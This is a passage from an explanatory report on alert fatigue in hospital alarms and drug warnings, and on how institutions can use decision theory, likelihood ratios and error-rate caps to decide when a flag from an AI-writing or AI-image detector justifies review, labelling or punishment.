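Busy clinicians accepted about as many reminders as others did, but clinicians who got more reminders per visit, or who kept getting the same reminder about the same patient, accepted fewer. After adjustment for other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of acceptance, and each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% drop.

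Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they couldn't check a million reminders by hand. But ignoring reminders could be what causes the repeats. A clinician who gives a vaccine when reminded has no reason to see that reminder again, while one who ignores it may see it at every visit. Clinicians who ignore reminders for any reason would then get more reminders and more repeats.

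Acceptance of six new reminders did not decline steadily in the months after they were introduced, so people did not simply tire of an alert as it grew older. But in an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Reviews of drug warnings have found no consistent link between the number of warnings and the share that doctors override.

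Someone can also distrust alarms without being tired of them. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff said useless alerts tired them less. One said the hospital's alerts were ineffective, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved". This person would probably report little fatigue on a questionnaire and still miss a real alert.

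### Slow responses to hospital monitors

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level leaves a set range. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. Only 12.9% of the alarms about patients' condition called for action in intensive care, and 1.0% on an ordinary ward.

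The researchers then looked at potentially serious alarms that sounded when no staff were in the room. The table shows a statistical model's estimates of nurses' response times, by the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient's equipment had raised in the previous two hours.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
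| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The slowdown on the ward was uneven. After 80 or more such alarms, nurses answered half of the next ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than after a quiet period. But the slowest quarter went unanswered for nearly an hour or more, compared with about 18 minutes or more after a quiet period. This pattern may come from a few patients, since very few had so many alarms.

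The study was too small to adjust for workload. A nurse monitoring a restless child may also have been busy with another patient, so the result is consistent with learned distrust but doesn't prove it.

A larger study at the same hospital followed in 2017. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms, or about one in 235, required action, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). The hospital's own summary, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, reports that nurses with only one patient responded faster, which suggests that workload matters. Responses also slowed a little with each hour of a shift, which is consistent with fatigue. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than more experienced nurses, perhaps because they hadn't yet learned how rarely an alarm signaled a real problem.

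But nurses answered the alarms that called for action in under a minute on average, compared with about seven minutes for alarms in general. They apparently had a good idea of which alarms would matter, based on the type of alarm or what they knew about the child. Much of the slowness may therefore have been sensible. However, this finding rests on at most 50 alarms, and even a short average response time can include a dangerous delay.

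### From ignored warnings to harmed patients

Doctors who prescribe by computer get warnings when two drugs may interact. In the clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, doctors accepted fewer than 1% of warnings about interactions and allergies. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that doctors at practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction warnings. Those practices had already removed many unimportant warnings, which may be why doctors took the rest more seriously, although the two studies also involved different doctors and software.

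Doctors can be right to override a warning, for example when they know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. The Harvard study reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode warnings most often, and classified 68% of the overrides as appropriate. The other 32% exposed patients to risks such as a severe drop in blood pressure. These shares may not apply to clinicians who override warnings less often.

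There is some evidence that ignoring good warnings leads to injury. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, describes a study by Wong and colleagues that found 16.5 definite and potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. This shows that ignoring a good warning is dangerous, as expected, since reviewers presumably judge an override inappropriate because the drug was risky for that patient. It doesn't show that false alarms caused the doctors to ignore the good warnings.

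The best test is to remove false alarms and see whether people act more safely. In 2018 and 2019, nine Dutch intensive care units switched in random order to software that warned doctors only about high-risk drug combinations. After adjustment, patients received 12% fewer of those combinations. But only five of the units had used interaction warnings before, so the 12% drop combines the benefit of fewer warnings in those units with the benefit of introducing warnings in the other four. The study's main measure was risky prescriptions, not harm to patients.

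A trial of bed alarms, which sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up, found no clear effect on falls. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) assigned 18 wards in Melbourne to use fewer alarms or none, with each ward switching at a randomly chosen time. With fewer alarms, the estimated number of falls rose by 0.22 per 1,000 patient days, with a plausible range from 1.89 fewer to 2.34 more. The hospitals had agreed beforehand that the alarms were worth their cost only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 days, and the result narrowly met the trial's test for ruling out a benefit that large. The effect of removing the alarms altogether was less certain, though patients reported that their sleep was disturbed less.

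Falls didn't clearly go up or down when there were fewer alarms. They might have gone down if false alarms had been distracting nurses from real danger. But wards often missed their targets for alarm use, so the trial may have compared conditions too similar to reveal an effect in either direction.

Other research on alarms mostly measures the burden on staff. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30, including some in which staff switched alarms off. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* found that fewer nurses reported somebody ignoring an important alarm after their intensive care unit began using software to customize its alarms. But this finding rests on nurses' impressions, from 66 surveys before the change and 44 after.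 *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of intensive care, warns that studies of better alarm management rarely measured what happened to patients. So there is good evidence that people ignore many alarms or delay answering them, but much less evidence that earlier false alarms lead to patients being harmed.

### Rejecting an accurate accuser

Reviewers may distrust an accusation even if they have never dealt with a false alarm. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge written accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation. Half of the accounts were lies. Each came with a verdict and a confidence level that participants believed were from an AI lie detector. The researchers had made up the verdicts. They told some participants that the detector was 89%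 accurate and others that it was 54% accurate, and made its verdicts right about that often.

The 373 people in the final sample rated each account on a scale equivalent to 0 (certain lie) to 100 (certain truth). On average, they rated accounts that the accurate detector labelled as lies 17 points more truthful than the detector did, but rated accounts it labelled as true only 3 points less truthful. The gap was largest when the detector was most confident that an account was a lie.

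This made their judgments worse. Given one true account and one lie picked at random, the accurate detector would rate the true one as more truthful 90% of the time, while people who saw its verdicts would do so 76% of the time. With the inaccurate detector, the figures were 54% for the detector and 57% for people, which was not a significant difference.

The finding about confidence is less certain than the drop in accuracy. Someone who ignored the detector and rated everything near the middle of the scale would also end up furthest from its most confident verdicts. But that wouldn't explain why people resisted accusations more than other verdicts. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people generally assume others are honest and are reluctant to call someone a liar. Participants also tended to think they were better than the detector at spotting lies, even when they knew it was 89% accurate.

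A human check can therefore remove correct flags as well as wrong ones. But whether a reviewer should be reluctant to accept a flag depends on how common lies are. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 accounts are lies and that the detector is 89% accurate on both lies and truths. It would flag about 45 liars and 105 honest people, so 70% of its flags would be wrong. The reluctance that hurt participants in the experiment would then protect many honest people.

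Loconte and colleagues showed every participant the detector's verdict. In an earlier experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, some participants could choose whether to see one, and those who asked for it followed its accusations more readily than people who saw it automatically. A teacher who runs a single essay through a detector because it seems odd has also asked for a verdict and may be too ready to believe a flag, while a moderator who faces hundreds of automatic flags a day may be too ready to dismiss them.

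### How far this applies to photographs and essays

None of these studies tested people who review flagged photographs, videos or essays, and there are reasons to expect them to respond differently. A nurse who enters the room can usually see at once whether the child is in trouble, so the nurse learns something about the monitor from each false alarm. Someone who reviews a flagged essay may never learn who wrote it. That reviewer could trust a bad detector for years, as some instructors at Washington State University apparently did when they reported students on a detector's result alone. Reviewers might also come to distrust a detector because of news reports or one memorable mistake, so their distrust might have little to do with its precision.

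Correct but harmless alarms are probably a problem in AI detection too. Instagram's "Made with AI" labels on lightly retouched photographs were alarms of this kind, and so is a flag on an essay that a student polished with AI in a course that allows it. People who see many such flags may start to ignore all flags, including those on images of invented scenes and essays that students didn't write.

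The harm caused by a tired reviewer also depends on what happens to items that nobody checks properly. If flagged posts stay online until a moderator removes them, a moderator who skips checks will let fakes through. If the platform hides flagged posts until a moderator clears them, skipping checks keeps genuine posts hidden. In a hospital, an ignored alarm can only leave a patient without help, but on a platform that hides posts first, alert fatigue can add to over-suspicion because the people meant to correct the detector's mistakes have stopped looking for them.

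## How to choose a level of suspicion

Detectors and reviewers will always flag some genuine items and miss some fakes, so anyone who acts on a suspicion has to decide how much evidence is enough. In decision theory, that depends on how likely the item is to be fake and how much harm each kind of error would do.

### The cost rule

Suppose a university suspects that AI wrote an essay, and let p be the probability that it did. Call the cost of wrongly punishing an honest student C_FP, and the cost of letting a cheat go C_FN. If the university punishes the student, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the student is honest with probability 1 − p. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Punishment is the better choice when:

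(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

This is the same as:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrongful punishment is as bad as a missed cheat, the university should act when the probability of cheating exceeds 50%. If it is 20 times as bad, the probability must exceed 20/21, or about 95%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) applies the same rule to courts. In a criminal trial, a wrongful conviction might be considered nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, in which case conviction requires a 90% probability of guilt.

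The rule can also justify acting on a weak suspicion. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that must approve or refuse card payments. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and the bank also loses the 2% it would have earned. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, while approving it loses the whole amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%, so most of the payments it refuses may be legitimate.

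### How strong a flag has to be

To apply the rule to a flag, it helps to use odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Bayes' theorem then becomes:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if AI wrote the essay than if a person did. For a flag, it is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. The cost rule says to act when the odds after the evidence exceed C_FP/C_FN. With π as the base rate, the flag is strong enough when:

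likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π)/π

If 12% of essays are AI-written and a wrongful punishment is 20 times as bad as a missed cheat, punishment is justified only if the evidence has a likelihood ratio of at least 20 × 0.88/0.12, or about 147. A flag from a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate has a ratio of only 90. Halving the false positive rate without changing the detection rate would raise the ratio to 180, which is enough.

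| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed | Probability of AI after a flag worth 90 | Probability of AI after a flag worth 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 99% | 99% |
| 12% | 147 | 92% | 96% |
| 1% | 1,980 | 48% | 65% |

The earlier example of 10,000 essays gives the same answer. At the 12% base rate, the weaker detector flagged 1,080 AI-written essays and 88 human ones. Punishing every flagged student would stop 1,080 cheats, but the 88 wrongful punishments would do as much harm as 1,760 missed cheats.

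The figure of 90 is an average over all flagged essays, and a score that barely crosses the threshold is much weaker evidence of AI writing. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a score right at this detector's threshold is only about 7 times as likely for an AI essay as for a human one. The university would minimise the expected cost by raising the threshold until this likelihood ratio reaches 147.

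A flag is also weaker evidence when students are allowed to use AI for some purposes. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, argue that an institution should ask whether someone broke its rules, not whether AI contributed to the text. They describe two academics reviewing papers for a conference. One writes a review and has AI correct the English, which most conferences allow. The other breaks the rules by pasting a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot, but writes every word of the review personally. A detector would be more likely to flag the first review.

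Suppose a fifth of rule-abiding students have AI polish their wording, which their course allows. Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts that Karr and colleagues had AI reword. If a detector flagged 64% of the polished essays and 1% of the rest, the false positive rate among all students who followed the rules would be:

0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.01 ≈ 13.6%

The likelihood ratio falls from 90 to about 7, and at a 12% base rate fewer than half of the flagged students would have broken a rule. Before it punishes anyone, a university that allows any polishing therefore needs to measure how often its detector flags polished essays.

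### Setting a policy cap

Jabarian and Imas propose a simpler approach. An institution first chooses a policy cap, the highest false positive rate it will accept. It then adjusts each detector's threshold to meet the cap and picks the detector that misses the least AI text. This comparison is fairer than using one score threshold for every detector, because different detectors' scores mean different things.

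The table shows the share of AI texts that each detector still caught under two caps. The ranges cover texts from four language models.

| Detector | Caught under a 0.5% cap | Caught under a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 99.7–99.9% | 99.7–99.95% |
| Originality.ai | 77–99% | 86–99.6% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 97–99.8% |
| RoBERTa | 0.2–0.4% | 0.3–0.6% |

GPTZero's false positive rate stayed at 0.7% at every usable threshold, so it could meet the 0.5% cap only by flagging nothing. The tool was therefore useless under that cap but excellent under a slightly higher one.

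These figures are less precise than they look. With 1,992 human texts, a 0.5% cap allows a detector to wrongly flag about ten. If it wrongly flags ten, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.9%. Jabarian and Imas also tuned these thresholds on the same texts they used for testing.

An institution can check a detector on its own old essays, as Isley and colleagues did with applications from before ChatGPT. With a 90% detection rate, the false positive rate must be below about 0.6% to give a likelihood ratio of at least 147. To support a rate that low, the institution would need to test about 490 human essays and get no flags. At a 1% base rate, it would need about 6,600.

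A cap doesn't necessarily minimise the expected cost. The table below assumes scores that follow a bell curve, the detector from the essay example, and a university that punishes everyone the detector flags. A wrongful punishment again counts as much as 20 missed cheats.

| Base rate | Cost per 10,000 essays with no detector | Cost with a 0.5% false positive rate | Lowest possible cost | False positive rate at the lowest cost |
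|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 1,255 | 1,247 | 0.4% |
| 12% | 1,200 | 1,061 | 530 | 0.07% |
| 1% | 100 | 1,005 | 71 | 0.005% |

When half the essays are AI-written, using the full 0.5% allowance is almost ideal. When only 1% are AI-written, using the full allowance does ten times as much harm as having no detector. The allowance is a maximum, so the university could still choose a stricter threshold.

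But a cap protects honest students when cheating is very common. If 90% of essays were AI-written, the threshold that does the least harm overall would wrongly flag 2% of honest students. That rate would be far higher than in the table, just because more of their classmates cheated. A university may reasonably think it owes each honest student the same protection, however many others cheat.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want institutions to choose the acceptable error rate before seeing any cases. Otherwise, staff convinced that a particular student cheated could loosen the standard to fit that belief.

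### Matching the action to the evidence

A platform needs different thresholds for different actions, because wrongly labelling a photograph does less harm than wrongly banning the photographer. The table applies the cost rule to a platform that finds a suspicious picture, using example values for the relative harms.

| Action | Harm of doing this to a real picture, compared with missing a fake | Probability must exceed | Likelihood ratio needed if 12% are fake | Likelihood ratio needed if 1% are fake |
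|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a moderator to look | 0.2 | 17% | 1.5 | 20 |
| Add a warning label | 1 | 50% | 7 | 99 |
| Remove the picture | 5 | 83% | 37 | 495 |
| Ban the account | 20 | 95% | 147 | 1,980 |

If 12% of pictures are fake, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 justifies removing the picture but not banning the account. If 1% are fake, the same flag justifies only a closer look. The harm from a mistake also depends on the picture, so the platform would need much stronger evidence to remove an evacuation notice than a holiday photo.

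Some institutions impose their harshest penalty on the basis of a single detector score. *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that students in China can lose their degrees if a detector scores their thesis above 20%. Commercial detectors have scored a Chinese literary text from the year 675 above 50%. Even if a score of 20% meant a 20% probability of AI use, the rule would punish students who were probably honest.

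A more accurate detector can justify a stronger response. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) describes how the AI conference NeurIPS ran the detector Pangram on every submission to its 2026 position paper track and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, without review. In the paper's own test, Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, so its false positive rate on such texts is plausibly no higher than 0.11%. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about one of the roughly 970 submissions, even if people had written them all. But position papers may differ from abstracts, and the rate doesn't cover authors who used AI only in ways the rules allowed.

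Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia recommend a ladder of responses to a suspicious text: do nothing, ask for clarification, request a detailed statement of AI use, have a person investigate, and finally impose a penalty. Each step requires stronger evidence than the one before, and a detector's report alone is never enough for a penalty. Even an investigation needs some evidence, because it can harm people who are later cleared.

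### A cheap screen, then independent evidence

A university can use a detector to decide which essays to check and then look for evidence of a different kind. Suppose it interviews every student whose essay is flagged. If 80% of cheats and 5% of honest students can't explain their essays, a failed interview has a likelihood ratio of 16. When the two kinds of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

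90 × 16 = 1,440

If 12% of students cheat, a student who is flagged and fails the interview has a 99.5% probability of having cheated. About 4 of the 88 honest students whom the detector flagged would fail the interview. If only 1% of students cheat, the probability would be 94%, just short of the required 95%.

The calculation assumes that the interviewer judges the student fairly. If an interviewer who has seen the detector's score fails half of the honest students instead of 5%, the interview's likelihood ratio drops to 1.6. The combined likelihood ratio is then 144, which is slightly too low even at a 12% base rate. The interviewer should therefore not know the score, or even which students the detector flagged.

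Hao recommends evidence about how the student wrote the essay, such as keystroke logs or a video of the writing session. People usually pause, go back and revise when they write, while someone who pastes or copies out a finished text leaves a different pattern. This evidence is easiest to collect in a supervised test. For coursework, the university would have to tell students in advance and think about their privacy.

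A gap between a student's coursework and exam results is weaker evidence. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a large sample from before modern AI assistants, in which students' unsupervised and supervised scores were only moderately related. Many honest students must therefore have done much better in one than in the other.

### Leaving a case open

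The university doesn't have to choose immediately between punishing a student and dropping the case. Suppose that holding a case open while it gathers evidence costs u, whether or not the student cheated. The university should then:

- drop the case if p < u / C_FN
- punish the student if p > 1 − u / C_FP
- gather more evidence if p is in between.

If u is 0.3 times the harm of a missed cheat, and a wrongful punishment is 20 times as harmful as a missed cheat, the university should drop cases below 30% and punish only above 98.5%. The threshold for punishment is higher than the original 95% because the university can still get more evidence. A student with a 92% probability of having cheated falls between these thresholds and should get an interview.

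In some cases, better evidence will never emerge. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want "insufficient evidence" to be an acceptable result, especially for short texts, because forcing a verdict when cheating is rare mostly produces wrong accusations. But leaving a case open can itself punish the student, as it did the Australian nursing student who applied for jobs with "results withheld" on her transcript. Universities therefore need a deadline after which they close such cases in the student's favour.

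### When there are too many flags to check

Each flag also takes up a reviewer's time. Investigating the 1,168 flags in the essay example at two hours each would take about 2,300 hours. A university with 1,000 hours can investigate 500 cases properly. It could check 500 flags at random, which would include about 462 cheats and 38 honest students, or raise the threshold until the detector flags only 500 essays. If the scores follow a bell curve, nearly all of the essays flagged at the higher threshold would be AI-written.

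Real detectors may not perform this well, as GPTZero's result under the 0.5% cap shows, so the university should first check that a stricter threshold removes false flags. Either way, fewer flags reduce the risk of alert fatigue.

How urgently a platform needs to check a picture depends on both how likely it is to be fake and how much harm it would do if it were. A picture of a missile strike with a 20% chance of being fake may deserve attention before a celebrity picture with a 60% chance, if a fake strike picture would do ten times as much harm.

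### If people disagree about the costs

Nobody can measure exactly how much worse a wrongful punishment is than a missed cheat, and the two mistakes harm different people. Nakajima and Mizuno note that a researcher whom a journal wrongly flags has to contest the verdict, while undisclosed AI writing burdens reviewers and editors. Adding up the harm can hide the fact that a few honest people suffer most of it.

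A university that acts on flags has already judged how bad a wrongful punishment is compared with a missed case of cheating, even if it never wrote that judgment down. If it punishes students when the probability of cheating is 92%, it implicitly treats a wrongful punishment as at most 12 times as bad as a missed case. If the university states this ratio, students and staff can challenge it.

The decision to punish often doesn't depend on exactly how much worse a wrongful punishment is than a missed cheat. At a 12% base rate of cheating, the odds that a student who is flagged and then fails an interview cheated are about 196 to 1. Anyone who thinks a wrongful punishment is less than 196 times as bad as a missed cheat would therefore punish the student. A policy can also cap the risk to honest students, whatever the total harm.

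### If the base rate is unknown or changing

A university can estimate its base rate from the share of essays that a detector flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

If a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate flags 11.7% of essays, about 12% are AI-written. This estimate is less reliable when flags are rare. If the detector flags 1.9% of essays, the estimate is about 1%, but it would be 1.6% if the false positive rate were really 0.5%. In either case, a flag alone is much too weak as evidence to justify punishment.

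Elkan shows how to correct a probability when the base rate changes. Suppose a detector's probabilities are accurate for a collection in which half the texts are AI-written, and it gives an essay a 98% chance of being AI-written. If only 12% of the essays in a course are AI-written, the correct probability is 87%, and if only 1% are, it is 33%. The correction works only if nothing else about the writing has changed.

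That assumption can fail when a new AI model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts and trained detectors on the results, setting every detector to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of the rewrites by a newer one, Muse-Glimmer. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of only 3.8 for text from that model, although the false positive rate was still 1%.

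Pangram also missed 80% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but it hardly ever flagged human abstracts. Its flags were therefore still strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, or 180 if its false positive rate was as high as 0.11%. A clean result would have lowered a 12% suspicion only to about 10%. A university should recheck both error rates whenever students start using a new model. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* describes Jabarian and Imas's proposal for regular audits with published results.

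### If two detectors make the same mistakes

Running a second detector adds much less evidence if it tends to wrongly flag the same essays as the first. Suppose each detector catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If their errors are independent, two flags have a likelihood ratio of 8,100. But if one detector wrongly flags half of the human essays that the other wrongly flags, both will flag 0.5% of human essays, and the likelihood ratio will be only about 160.

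Detectors often make the same errors. In the test by Liang and colleagues, all seven detectors flagged the same 20% of the essays by English learners. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been at most 3%.

Courts have made the same mistake. *Legal Probabilism* describes the 1964 robbery case against Janet and Malcolm Collins, a Los Angeles couple who matched a description of the robbers. The prosecutor multiplied the probabilities of traits such as a beard and a mustache as if the traits were unrelated, and reached odds of 1 in 12 million. The Supreme Court of California later reversed the conviction.

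Acting on a flag from any one of several detectors raises the false positive rate. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, on the same human-written abstracts, and 11.9% of the abstracts received at least one flag. If the detectors' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 21%, so the errors overlapped, but not enough to keep false flags rare.

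The solution is to test the detectors together on human writing and treat them as a single detector with one false positive rate. When Nakajima and Mizuno did this, they reduced false flags to about 1%. The detectors still caught more than 99% of the rewrites from a typical model but missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's.

Detectors can also disagree. If AI wrote 12% of essays and the detectors' errors were independent, an essay with one flag and one clean result would have a 55% chance of being written by AI. A clean result from another good detector is therefore a reason to seriously doubt the flag, provided the student didn't pick that result from many attempts.

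### If cheats learn to avoid detection

Some people run AI text through "humanizer" software that rewrites it to get past detectors. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on text rewritten by one such tool, StealthGPT. Across different models and kinds of writing, GPTZero missed 26–77% of the rewritten texts, while Pangram missed at most 5%.

A university may respond to evasion by lowering its threshold, but this makes more honest students suspects. If half of all cheats learn to avoid a detector and the false positive rate stays the same, the likelihood ratio of a flag falls by half. Under the cost rule, the university then needs more evidence before punishing anyone, because a larger share of the flagged students are honest.

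More cheats would escape detection, and the best response to this harm is to use evidence that is harder to fake, such as supervised writing. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia also recommend testing detectors on people who know about them and are trying to evade them. They warn against treating an honest declaration of AI use as grounds for suspicion, because people would then declare less.

### If some honest writers face a higher risk

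A detector's false positive rate can be much higher for a few students than it is on average. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) shows that protecting every student equally may be impossible without making the detector useless.

The distance between a student's writing and AI writing ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A detector's detection rate can exceed that student's false positive rate by at most this distance. If one student's writing is 0.05 from AI writing, and the university promises that nobody will face a false positive rate above 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

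Better software could not get around this limit, but Garland's numbers are illustrations, not measurements. The same mathematics shows that if a good detector rarely flags anyone in a group, the group can't contain many such writers. Pangram caught 93.5% of the abstracts that GPT-5 rewrote and flagged almost no human ones, so at most about one in 800 of the human authors could have been within 0.05 of GPT-5's writing. But these were published scientists, and students writing short answers in a second language may write much more like AI.

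Garland recommends measuring false positive rates separately for different groups and types of assignment. A university could then apply its cap to each group and stop using the detector for groups that exceed it. The university could also ask for other evidence, since Garland's limit applies only to judging a single text without knowing how the student usually writes.

### If it is unfair to punish on statistics alone

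Philosophers have long asked whether a high probability of guilt is enough to justify punishing somebody. *Legal Probabilism* describes a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. A randomly chosen spectator probably didn't pay, yet it seems wrong for the organisers to win a lawsuit against that person on that basis. In another example, 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but convicting one at random still seems unjust.

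In *Against Legal Probabilism*, Smith quotes the lawyer Thomas Starkie, who objected in 1824 that convicting on any finite probability would mean "an innocent man should be sacrificed for the sake of punishing the rest".

A detector's flag is better evidence than the numbers at the rodeo, because it depends on what the student submitted. The base rate is more like those numbers, since it applies equally to everyone in the course. But a university that punishes every flagged student still knows that some of them are innocent and has not tried to find out which.

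Some philosophers reply that our discomfort with statistics is a bias. Eyewitnesses also make mistakes, and a court that preferred a weak witness to a reliable statistic would convict more innocent people. Some US appeals courts have allowed convictions based almost entirely on a DNA match from a database. In one case, the judge referred to a one in one quintillion chance that the material came from someone else, and AI-text detectors are far less accurate than that.

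Others argue that a verdict needs reasonably complete evidence as well as a high probability. This is a strong objection to relying on a detector's flag alone, because a university can usually interview the student or ask for drafts. When a flag alone is enough for punishment, the threat also gives little reason to be honest to students whose natural style regularly triggers the detector, because they face punishment whether they cheat or not.

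Requiring more evidence doesn't remove every error. In the interview example, about 4 honest students would still fail both checks. A detector can't provide certainty either, because, as Schnell explains, the probability that AI wrote a text reaches 100% only if no person could have written it. Taken literally, Starkie's principle would rule out punishment based on any fallible evidence, including witness testimony.

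More practically, the accused should have a fair chance to answer. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia point out that a score such as 0.87 gives an author no claim to dispute. They want the accused to see which rule they allegedly broke, what the detector tested and how often it is wrong on similar work. A student could then show that the detector had never been tested on assignments like theirs, or that their course allowed the kind of editing that caused the flag.
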